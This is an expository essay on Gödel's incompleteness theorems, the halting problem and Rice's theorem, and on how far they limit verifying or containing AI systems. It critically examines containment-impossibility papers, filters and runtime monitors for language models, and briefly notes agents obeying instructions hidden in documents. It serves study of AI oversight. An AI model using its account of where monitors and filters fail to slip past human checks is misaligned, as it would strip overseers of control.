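# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem as limits on verifying AI, and why finite systems escape them

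## What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, in the first of his incompleteness theorems, that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to recognise, settles every statement of arithmetic. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about what a program computes, a result now called Rice's theorem. AI systems are computer programs, and people who doubt that anybody could verify their safety often base their argument on these theorems. How far the theorems support that argument depends on their exact wording, especially on which programs they cover and how much memory they allow.

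The work began as an answer to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who believed, as Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, that mathematicians could in principle decide every mathematical question. In the 1920s his school looked for a procedure that would tell whether a given sentence of logic is provable, a proof that the axioms of arithmetic settle every arithmetical statement, and an elementary proof that those axioms never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's 1931 paper ended the hope of finding either proof, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing ended the hope of finding the procedure. Turing's theorem is the better starting point, although it came later, because the other results follow from it in a few lines.

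### Programs as data

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, reduced what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper to the operations of a simple machine. (*Entscheidungsproblem* means "decision problem", the first of Hilbert's tasks.) A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. A fixed table lists, for each state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next.

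Turing set no limit on the length of the tape. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Computability*, call an infinite tape unrealistic and instead describe one that gains a blank square whenever the machine moves past the last one. This doesn't change the theory. At any moment the machine has used only finitely many squares, but it can always use more. A machine in Sedgewick and Wayne's *Turing Machines* shows why this matters. It subtracts 1 from a binary number by moving left until it finds a 1 to borrow from. If the input is zero, it finds none and moves left along blank tape forever, which it could not do if the tape had an end.

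Turing next treated a machine as a piece of text. The table specifies the machine completely and is a finite string of symbols, so he could translate it into digits. A four-state machine that prints 010101 and so on without end becomes the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. One machine's description can then be written on another machine's tape as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, whose tape holds another machine's description and input. It looks up the described rules and carries them out one after another, producing whatever the other machine would have produced. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs a program from its memory.

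A language or machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program in this way, given unlimited time and memory. Java, C and Python qualify, and so do spreadsheets and some very simple cellular automata. These unrelated designs all compute exactly the same things, which is the main evidence for the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. Nobody can prove the thesis, but nobody has found a counterexample in eight decades either. Because of it, the proofs below can use ordinary pseudocode instead of tapes.

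### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Particular cases can be easy or very hard, and it is difficult to tell which from a glance at the code. Sedgewick and Wayne put two short loops side by side. Each keeps replacing a whole number x until it reaches 1, and each halves x when x is even. When x is odd, one loop replaces it by 2x + 1 and the other by 3x + 1. The first loop stops only if x starts as a power of 2, since any odd number above 1 turns into a larger odd number, and so on for ever. Whether the second stops from every positive start is the Collatz conjecture, which has occupied mathematicians for decades. (From −17 it comes back to −17, and so never stops.)

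Turing's theorem concerns all the cases at once. A yes-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if one procedure answers every case correctly and always finishes. The halting problem is undecidable, and the usual proof assumes a procedure that decides it and then builds a program on which that procedure fails:

```
halts(p, x):             # the assumed procedure
    always finishes
    returns TRUE  if program p stops on input x
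    returns FALSE if program p runs for ever on input x

contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is TRUE:
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

1. If somebody has written `halts`, then anybody can write `contrary`, which only adds a few lines around a call to it.
2. `contrary` takes the text of a program p and calls `halts` on p, with p's own text as the input. This is legitimate, because the text of a program is data like any other.
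3. `contrary` has a text of its own. Run `contrary` on that text.
4. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns TRUE, then `contrary` goes into its loop and never stops, so TRUE was wrong. If it returns FALSE, then `contrary` stops at once, so FALSE was wrong. By assumption it must return one or the other. So no such procedure exists.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table that lists every program down the side and every program's text along the top. Each cell shows whether the program in that row stops on the text in that column. On each program's text, `contrary` does the opposite of what the table's diagonal shows for that program. It therefore differs from every row in at least one place, even though, as a program, it should be one of the rows.

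A real checker that never gives a wrong answer can return neither TRUE nor FALSE on its own version of `contrary`, so it runs forever. Then `contrary`, which is waiting for the checker's answer, never stops either. Anyone who trusts the checker therefore knows that `contrary` never stops, and could add that answer to the checker as a special case. But the improved checker has its own `contrary`, which it can't answer either, so no finite number of these repairs will make the checker complete.

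In his 1936 paper, Turing considered machines meant to print the digits of a number for ever, and asked whether a given machine would keep printing, not whether it would halt. He called a machine that keeps printing "circle-free". In his proof, he imagined a machine that tests every description number in turn and copies one digit from each circle-free machine it finds. When it reaches its own number, it has to copy a digit from itself that it has not yet worked out, so it gets stuck. Turing knew of a shorter diagonal proof but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He went on to show that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol, say 0. Of the paper's results, this is the closest in form to the safety question of whether a system will ever produce a certain output.

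If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But running a program can't confirm that it never stops. A billion steps without a stop show only that the program needs more than a billion steps, if it stops at all. Jiang and colleagues call a problem of this kind partially decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that confirms every "yes" but may never finish on a "no". Some non-halting programs can be detected because they return to exactly the same state, but a program with unlimited tape can keep filling new squares and never repeat a state.

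No method can confirm non-halting for every program that never halts. If such a method existed, one could alternate its steps with the program's until either the program halted or the method reported that it never would. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The claim "the system never does X" has the same form as "the program never halts". Running the system for long enough on the right input will reveal a violation if there is one, but running it without a violation, for any length of time, does not prove that none will occur.

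### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every behavioural property of programs, except the trivial ones that all programs have or none has. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which inputs a program halts on and what it returns for them. "Returns an even number on every input" is a behavioural property, and so is "returns the administrator's password on some input".

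The proof is a reduction, a translation of one problem into another which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. Here it turns any question about halting into a question about the chosen property, B. Let `silent` be a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose for the moment that `silent` lacks B. Since B is not trivial, some program has it. Call that one `sample`. Now take any program p and input x whose halting is in question, and write out a new program:

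```
q(y):
    run p on x           # throw away the result
    return sample(y)
```

If p stops on x, then q gets past its first line and computes exactly what `sample` computes, so q has B. If p never stops on x, then q never gets past its first line, whatever its input y, and behaves exactly like `silent`, so q lacks B. Suppose a procedure could decide B for every program. We could then find out whether p stops on x by writing q, which takes almost no time, and applying the procedure to it, without having to run q. Turing's theorem rules out such a procedure. If `silent` has B, the same argument works for the property of lacking B, and a procedure that decides one of these properties also decides the other.

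Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, because two programs can compute the same function while only one of them has the property. Some of these properties are decidable. We can check "has fewer than 500 lines" by counting, and "contains no command that opens a network connection" by reading the text, if the language makes such commands recognisable. The theorem also does not apply to "stops within 1,000 steps on the input 7", since a fast program and a slow one may compute the same function. We can decide this property by running the program for 1,000 steps.

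Some questions that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. Sedgewick and Wayne list several about the inner workings of a program, such as whether a certain statement ever executes or whether the program gives a variable a value before using it. Each has its own reduction. The first is almost the same as the reduction above. If the statement comes directly after a line that runs p on x, and nothing else leads to it, then it executes if and only if p stops.

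### From halting to Gödel's first theorem

The limits described so far apply to procedures. Gödel's theorems limit what can be proved, and connecting the two requires the notion of a formal theory. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a machine can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a string of symbols is a correct proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

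Two theories come up often, Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA has a few axioms about zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property that PA's language can express, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine. ZFC is far stronger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.

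Both theories can express facts about programs. A run that stops is a finite sequence of tape contents and states, so a single number can encode it. "Program p stops on input x" then becomes the arithmetic statement "there is a number that encodes a finished run of p on x". When p does stop, PA can prove it, in effect by writing out the run. "Program p never stops on x" means that no number encodes such a run, and checking finitely many numbers cannot establish that.

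Aaronson (2011), in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, derives Gödel's first theorem from this in a paragraph. Suppose a sound theory T proved every true statement of the form "program p never stops on input x". Then the following would work:

```
decide(p, x):
    for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
        run p on x for n steps
            if it has stopped: return "stops"
        take the n-th string of symbols, in order of length
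            if it is a proof in T of "p never stops on x":
                return "never stops"
```

If p stops, the first test eventually detects it. If p never stops, T has a proof of this by assumption, and the search eventually finds it. Since T is sound, it proves that p never stops only if that is true. So `decide` would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore, for every sound theory T of this kind, there are programs that never stop although T does not prove it. T doesn't prove that they stop either, because that is false, so T is incomplete.

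The argument also gives a specific example. Let `seek` be a program that searches all the proofs in T for a proof of the sentence "`seek` never stops", and stops if it finds one. (A program can obtain its own text by much the same method that lets `contrary` run on itself.) If `seek` ever stopped, T would have proved a falsehood. Since T is sound, `seek` runs for ever, and T contains no proof of that fact. Gödel's original sentence is similar, a statement of arithmetic constructed from the description of the theory that is true exactly if the theory does not prove it. If T is ZFC, then ZFC cannot settle whether `seek` stops.

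The theorem doesn't require soundness. Gödel assumed a condition weaker than soundness but stronger than consistency, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough. Aaronson's version of Rosser's proof replaces the halting problem with an easier task. A procedure is given a program that answers yes or no if it stops, and must predict that answer. If the program never stops, the procedure may predict either answer, but it must still finish. No procedure can do this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that obtains the prediction of its own answer and gives the opposite one. A consistent and complete theory would make the task possible, because a procedure could search for a proof or a refutation of "the program answers yes" and predict yes if it found a proof first or no if it found a refutation first. So no consistent theory of the relevant kind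 is complete.

"Of the relevant kind" means that the theory meets two conditions. First, a machine must be able to recognise its axioms; otherwise one could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom and have a complete theory that nobody can use. Second, the theory must contain some arithmetic, though seven basic axioms on the next number, addition and multiplication are enough, without any induction. The theorem can fail for theories with less arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable. More surprisingly, Alfred Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with both operations is too.

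A sentence is unprovable only relative to a particular theory, and any sentence unprovable in T is provable in the theory that adds it to T as an axiom. The first theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, a common misreading that *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also rejects. But adding an axiom doesn't give a reason to believe it. For a truth that ZFC doesn't prove, that reason would have to come from outside the methods mathematicians ordinarily accept.

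### The second theorem

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent theory T with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, expressed as the sentence "no proof in T ends in 0 = 1".

The program `seek` gives the idea of the proof, and a short online note, *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines*, outlines a similar argument. Suppose `seek` stops. Then T contains a proof that `seek` never stops, since it stops only on finding one. But T also proves that `seek` does stop, because the run can be written out as a proof. So if T is consistent, `seek` never stops. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T. If T could also prove its own consistency, it would therefore prove that `seek` never stops. Then `seek` would find that proof and stop, and T would be inconsistent.

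For the second theorem, "enough arithmetic" means somewhat more than for the first, because T has to reproduce an argument about its own proofs. The usual proofs need a limited form of induction, which PA and ZFC both have. The sentence about consistency must also express provability in a natural way. Rosser's trick used a modified notion of proof, which ignores a proof if a refutation of the same sentence comes earlier in the list. With that notion, a theory can easily "prove its consistency". These subtleties may help explain why the first complete proof of the second theorem, by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, did not appear until 1939.

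The second incompleteness theorem allows a theory's consistency to be proved in a different theory. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, for example, though this can reassure only someone who already trusts ZFC. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including that one. The difficulty becomes practical when a system has to rely on its own proofs or those of a copy. The main tool for that case is Löb's theorem, which is closely related to the second incompleteness theorem.

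### What the results leave open

Engineers who want more assurance than testing can give them use formal verification. They write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and then look for a mathematical proof that the system meets it, usually with software that searches for the proof, checks it, or does both. A verifier, in the sense needed here, is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and answers "satisfies it", "violates it" or "unknown". A sound verifier is one whose definite answers are always right. A complete verifier never answers "unknown" and always finishes. (This has nothing to do with a complete theory, though the word is the same.)

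In these terms, Rice's theorem means that if a specification requires a nontrivial behavioural property, no verifier that takes every program in a Turing-complete language as input can be both sound and complete. It can be either one alone, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "satisfies it" is complete. The interesting question is therefore how often a sound verifier can give an answer other than "unknown".

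A verifier that may answer "unknown" can still do a good deal. Jiang and colleagues mention a theorem of Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie about programs that contain only if-then-else and simple for-loops, in which the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Every such program stops on every input. A verifier for the specification "stops on every input" can therefore read a program's text, answer "satisfies it" if it finds only these constructions, and answer "unknown" otherwise. This verifier is sound and always finishes, because it uses a decidable property of the text to guarantee an undecidable property of the behaviour. However, it misses some good programs. For example, a program that stops on every input can compute Ackermann's function, a famously fast-growing function on the whole numbers, but no program built only from these constructions can. The verifier will therefore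 answer "unknown" for every correct implementation of that function. A better verifier could recognise those implementations too, but it would still miss other programs that always stop.

The theorems also do not rule out proofs about particular programs. Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. Whether one program meets one specification is a single yes-or-no question, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly. People want a proof so that they have reason to believe one of those answers. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one may take ingenuity, and Gödel's first theorem guarantees that for some programs a given theory contains no proof. A sound verifier that searches for proofs in PA or ZFC will therefore never verify a safe program whose safety that theory does not prove, however long it searches.

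The theorems reveal little about how common the missed cases are. Jiang and colleagues write that no machine gives correct answers to all instances of the halting problem, "or even most" of them. The diagonal argument doesn't establish the claim about most instances, and whether it is true depends on how one counts them. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side, a single procedure decides halting for a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. This is because in nearly all randomly chosen machines, the head soon runs off the end of the tape. The programs people write are very different from random ones, so neither claim is much of a guide to them.

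### Decidable problems and their cost

Decidable problems differ in how much time and memory they take, and complexity theorists sort them into classes by how these requirements grow with the length n of the input. P contains the yes-no problems that some procedure solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" has one. "No input of this length makes the circuit output 1" is in coNP, because a single input that makes the circuit output 1 refutes it. PSPACE allows polynomial memory and any amount of time, NEXPTIME is like NP but with certificates and checking times that may grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside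 PSPACE, PSPACE lies inside NEXPTIME, and NEXPTIME lies inside EXPSPACE. Whether P and NP differ is still an open question, although most researchers suspect that they do, as Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it by a polynomial-time translation, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. A problem is intractable if it is decidable but the time or memory it requires grows too fast for large cases to be solved in practice. PSPACE is known to be strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, and NP strictly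 smaller than NEXPTIME, so problems complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE are provably intractable, while those complete for NP, coNP or PSPACE are only conjectured to be. Most theorems of this kind concern the worst case, the hardest input of each length, and typical inputs may be far easier.

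## The argument that no procedure can tell safe AI from unsafe AI

If a procedure could tell whether any given AI system will hurt people, it could also be used to solve the halting problem. No procedure can solve the halting problem, so no procedure can tell whether every AI system will hurt people. This is the most direct argument from the halting problem to AI safety, and its best-known version is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

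Alfonseca and colleagues write about superintelligence, which they define, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom had described ways of controlling such a machine, such as isolating it from the outside world or giving it harmless goals, and how each might fail. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a more favourable case, in which people can write down a perfectly reliable control strategy in a precise programming language, and experts can test the machine in complete isolation before deciding whether to release it. They argue that even then, no procedure could make that decision correctly every time.

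### The harming problem

They split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and an input D and returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it won't. Control(R, D) calls Harm and then blocks or allows the run. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The

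 requirement to let it act otherwise means that a machine can't be contained just by never switching it on.

To show that Harm can't exist, they write a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I         # T has no effect on the outside world
    HarmHumans()       # harms people, and takes a finite time
```

The first line hurts nobody, because T is isolated. The second line runs if and only if T stops on I. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE exactly when T stops on I, and Harm could be used to decide the halting problem. The harming problem is therefore undecidable, which is their Theorem 1.

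The proof is the reduction behind Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of the program `sample`. The two results differ slightly because Rice's theorem concerns what a program returns when it halts, whereas a program can do harm while running and never return anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore proves a version of Rice's theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. The same reduction works because the program performs no action while it waits for T. The paper also shows that harm, like halting, is only partially decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm that a program is harmful whenever it is, but no procedure can do the same for safe programs.

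Alfonseca and colleagues add that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate R in isolation. The proof doesn't use this claim, and as a general claim it is wrong, since one can sometimes see from a program's text that it contains no instruction affecting the outside world. Theorem 1 rules out every procedure that would answer correctly for all programs, whether by simulating them, reading them or using a method nobody has thought of yet.

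### From arbitrary programs to one superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs, so someone checking a single AI system could fairly object that the system is nothing like HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore add Assumption 2, about what a superintelligence must be. They assume that the superintelligence's program R can simulate a universal Turing machine. Its input D is the state of the world, which is arbitrarily complex and includes every input that a universal machine can take. Its language contains at least one operation that harms humans in a finite time.

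The first two parts make the argument stronger, because undecidability doesn't require a variety of programs. A universal machine can run any other machine, so a procedure that could decide, for each input, whether the universal machine halts would decide halting for every machine. HaltHarm is also a fixed program, which receives T and I as data. So the proof of Theorem 1 shows that there is a single program R for which no procedure can tell, for every D, whether R will do harm. The result therefore still applies if we care about only one program but want to know what it will do in every situation.

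The argument requires infinitely many possible inputs. If D could take only finitely many values, a table listing the correct answer for each value would decide every case. A machine with finite memory can store only finitely many different inputs.

Assumption 2 is still too weak for the argument. Imagine a system that simulates any machine its users describe and displays the result on a screen, whatever it is. This system can simulate a universal machine, and its programming language may well include a command that would hurt someone. But if the system never issues that command, Harm(R, D) is FALSE for every D, and a program that always prints FALSE decides it. The argument needs a link between the simulated computation and the harm, so that for suitable inputs R hurts people exactly when T halts. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* repeats the argument with the same gap, inferring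 undecidability from the premise that R's behaviour is at least as complex as any Turing machine's. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Inferring from this that no one can predict whether such an AI will cause harm would be a similar mistake. A system can be unpredictable in most respects and still predictably never do one particular thing.

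Amer and colleagues supply the condition the fixed-program argument needs to work. They call the recipient of a message "instructable" if there is a way to encode any program as a message so that the recipient performs exactly that program's actions. For an instructable recipient, no procedure can decide which messages lead to harm. The condition is demanding because the recipient must carry out every encoded program faithfully, with no limit on time or memory. They warn that an AI agent doesn't meet this condition merely because it reads documents and sometimes obeys instructions hidden in them.

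The fixed-program argument applies only to systems that do harm on some inputs, because if R is harmless on every input, Harm(R, D) is always FALSE and therefore decidable. The argument concerns the task of sorting dangerous requests to such a system from innocent ones. This task is realistic, since an AI that faithfully carries out whatever program it receives is such a system. But the argument doesn't rule out showing that a particular system is harmless on all inputs. The only remaining limit on answering that question is the one in Theorem 1, which applies to procedures that must handle arbitrary programs.

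### Predicting harm and preventing it

Alfonseca and colleagues use Theorem 1 and Assumption 2 to conclude, in Corollary 3, that "the containment problem is incomputable". This conclusion depends on their definition of Control as a function that predicts harm before the program runs. A guard could instead watch the program run and step in.

An operator can contain HaltHarm on every input without knowing whether T will halt, by letting T run indefinitely and cutting the power if the program ever reaches its second line. Amer and colleagues prove the general result. If people can specify the harmful actions in advance, and a monitor can observe every action and stop it before it happens, then the monitor can block all the harmful actions without interfering with anything else. This holds even though no procedure can determine from a program's text whether it will ever attempt a harmful action.

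Those conditions may not hold. Some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what the file contains. The monitor must then judge the contents before releasing them, and if the rule for judging them is undecidable, no monitor can apply it without error. A superintelligence seems the least likely system to do harm in one recognisable step. So the monitoring result doesn't show that people could contain one, but it does show that Corollary 3 follows only if recognising harm in time requires predicting what would happen next.

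### Formal verification and approximate answers

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss two ways around their result. They reject the first, formal verification, saying it is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence, they argue, would run on a program in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

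Part of this argument is weak, because a program written in a Turing-complete language may still be easy to verify, such as a Python program that uses only simple for-loops. The argument depends mainly on the forecast that no system within a verifiable class will be capable enough for the hardest problems. That could turn out to be right, but it is a forecast about engineering, and nothing in computability theory supports it.

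The second way around the result is to accept some mistakes. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues compare containment to other incomputable problems of practical importance, where researchers have made progress by settling for approximate solutions. They say that in the best case we would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This large concession is missing after the corollary in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the article. The earlier abstract also calls "containment" impossible in principle, where the later one has "total containment".

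Even "yet positive" slightly overstates what they proved. Undecidability guarantees that every procedure fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over a language model's outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The filter only has to pass the permitted items on a long, finite list of likely outputs and block everything else. For an undecidable rule, however, no single algorithm can construct such a filter from every finite list, because doing so for lists of one item would decide the rule. A low average error rate also offers little assurance against an adversary who searches for the exceptions.

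Alfonseca and colleagues point out that we already live with this kind of uncertainty. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people open apps every day, confident that it won't. They say it is not obvious whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. That seems a fair statement of the problem, though it is much weaker than the claim in their title.

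### The press release

*We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's announcement of the article, reported that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The theorem is that no one procedure gives the right answer for every program and input. This doesn't imply that any particular machine is impossible to control, since each might be controllable by a different method.

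The announcement also moves from one method of control to control in general. It describes an algorithm that first simulates the AI's behaviour and halts the AI if the behaviour would be harmful, and correctly reports that nobody can build a version that works in all cases. Its only comment on the other main approach, giving the machine goals that serve human interests, is that such ideas "have their limits". The article's case against that approach consists of Bostrom's examples of goals that go wrong, which may be good reasons for worry but aren't consequences of Theorem 1. The announcement also omits the concession about small error rates.

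Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the article, explains in the press release that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, so that an observer couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. He says this makes the algorithm unusable. Something like this does happen when a checker simulates a program that never ends, but the user can set a deadline and keep the AI switched off if it passes. Some harmless AI would then stay off, which is a real and possibly very large loss, but the checker is unusable only for someone who insists that it never make that mistake.

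The society also repeats the article's claim that we might not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because whether a machine is superintelligent is also undecidable. By Rice's theorem, no procedure could sort all possible programs by whether they are superintelligent, provided that superintelligence is a property of what they compute. People could still notice that a particular machine keeps solving problems that nobody else can.

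### Versions for language models

Since 2023 the argument has reappeared with language models in place of superintelligence. *The hard problem of hard alignment*, a 2023 blog post by Noetic Engines, applies it to a deliberately modest goal, guaranteeing that a model will never write a sentence advocating violence. Suppose an "alignment oracle" could tell, for any language model and any prompt, whether the model will ever write such a sentence. For any Turing machine T and input x, one can build a language model that simulates T on x, writing one innocuous sentence about each step and, if T halts, a sentence advocating violence. The oracle's answer about this model would show whether T halts on x, so no such oracle can exist.

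The post acknowledges that getting an existing language model to behave like this would take some work, but the proof needs only some program that counts as a language model, and a trivial one will do. The result has limited force for the same reason, since it applies to an oracle that must handle every program somebody might call a language model. The post also says it is mathematically impossible to prevent language models from advocating violence. This doesn't follow, because a filter that read each sentence before releasing it would stop the model in the proof, as long as it could recognise the one violent sentence. More reasonably, the post says that reducing the risk is worthwhile and that most alignment researchers aren't aiming for perfection anyway.

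Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use a diagonal argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a computable "judge", which decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and a verifier that decides whether a model's outputs will always satisfy the judge. Their counterpart of `contrary` is a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code, then produces an unacceptable output for at least one input if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned". Either verdict is therefore wrong, but a verifier that may answer "unknown" can avoid the error by giving that answer for this model. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts already proved to be aligned.

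The filter deserves more attention than the oracle because developers put filters on their models. Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce every finite string, and a rule that forbids some of those strings. They show that a filter can block every forbidden string and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is decidable, the filter can apply it directly to each output. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can decide whether the rule forbids a given string. They can search through the model's prompts and random choices until some combination produces the string, then see whether the filter blocks it. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string.

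If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a list of corrections could fix any finite number and make the filter perfect. A rule against programs that would do harm when run is undecidable, unlike a rule against a list of banned phrases. The theorem doesn't apply to a model with a fixed limit on output length, because such a model can produce only finitely many strings.

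### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that undecidability is only one of several reasons why nobody can fully verify an AI system. His main argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) is a regress. He argues that we can trust a proof only as much as we trust whatever checked it. That checker needs checking too, and the chain usually ends with a person whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking can raise the probability that a proof is right but never bring it to 100 per cent. Since an AI can itself serve as a verifier, he concludes that AI is unverifiable "and so potentially unsafe".

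The regress is a different problem from undecidability, because it also affects decidable questions, such as those in long division. The halting problem would remain undecidable even if every checker were infallible. The regress would also affect a program that plays noughts and crosses, yet Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, says that people can verify such a program from its source code and that it is in every sense safe. So the regress can't be what distinguishes advanced AI from simple programs. His 2016 paper also suggests that probabilistic checking can provide as much assurance as we are willing to spend resources on, which would be enough for most purposes.

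Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that the best we can hope for is "safer AI", and that this isn't good enough when the risk is to humanity as a whole. This may be his main disagreement with Alfonseca and colleagues, who treat a small error rate as something we would have to deal with. No theorem about computation settles what error rate is acceptable.

Yampolskiy also considers the objection that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers get to design theirs. He makes the same criticism of the containment proof, noting that it succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". He accepts the objection in theory, but estimates how likely it is to hold in practice. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so about 1 per cent of researchers care specifically about safety. If each of them is, generously, ten times as productive as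 the others, they do 10 parts in 109 of the work, or about 9 per cent. He infers a 91 per cent chance that the first general AI will be an arbitrary program and that Rice's limits will apply to it.

The attendance figures are old, and the chance of building the first general AI is probably not proportional to headcount. A more basic problem is that the argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem it means that a procedure must handle every program, while in Yampolskiy's estimate it means that the builders gave little thought to safety. A carelessly built AI may be extremely hard to verify, which is a serious worry, but it is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that its safety is impossible to prove.

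## The argument that some safe systems can never be proved safe

Undecidability concerns infinitely many cases at once, so it never shows that one particular program can't be proved safe. Incompleteness can show this, because for every theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorems, there are specific programs, short enough to print out, that are safe but that the theory doesn't prove safe. People who doubt that anyone could verify an AI system therefore have a second argument, and pointing out that a developer has only one system to verify doesn't answer it.

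The second incompleteness theorem supplies a simple example:

```
audit():
    for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
        take the n-th string of symbols, in order of length
        if it is a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1:
            HarmHumans()
```

The program `audit` does harm if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, and ZFC can prove this equivalence from the program's text. If ZFC also proved that `audit` never does harm, it would prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, `audit` is harmless but ZFC can't prove it. A ZFC proof that `audit` is harmless would mean that ZFC is inconsistent, so the program would eventually find a contradiction and do harm.

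The example depends on letting `audit` run without limit. If `audit` runs for only a fixed number of steps, it is safe as long as no ZFC proof below a certain length ends in a contradiction. If there is no such proof, ZFC can prove that there is none, though perhaps only with a very long proof.

### How small such a program can be

Researchers have measured how small a program like `audit` can be, even though it has to contain the axioms of set theory and the rules of logic. They used a function that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Its value for n, the busy beaver number BB(n), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before stopping when it starts on a blank tape. Machines that never stop are not counted.

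Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether an n-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. If it were still running then, it would never stop. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n. Aaronson also shows in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that any sound theory T of the usual kind proves the value of BB(n) for only finitely many n. Suppose a machine that searches for a contradiction in T has n states. If T proved that BB(n) = k, it could also prove that the machine is still running after k steps, by writing out those steps. T would then prove that the machine never stops, and therefore that T is consistent. The same reasoning works for every larger n.

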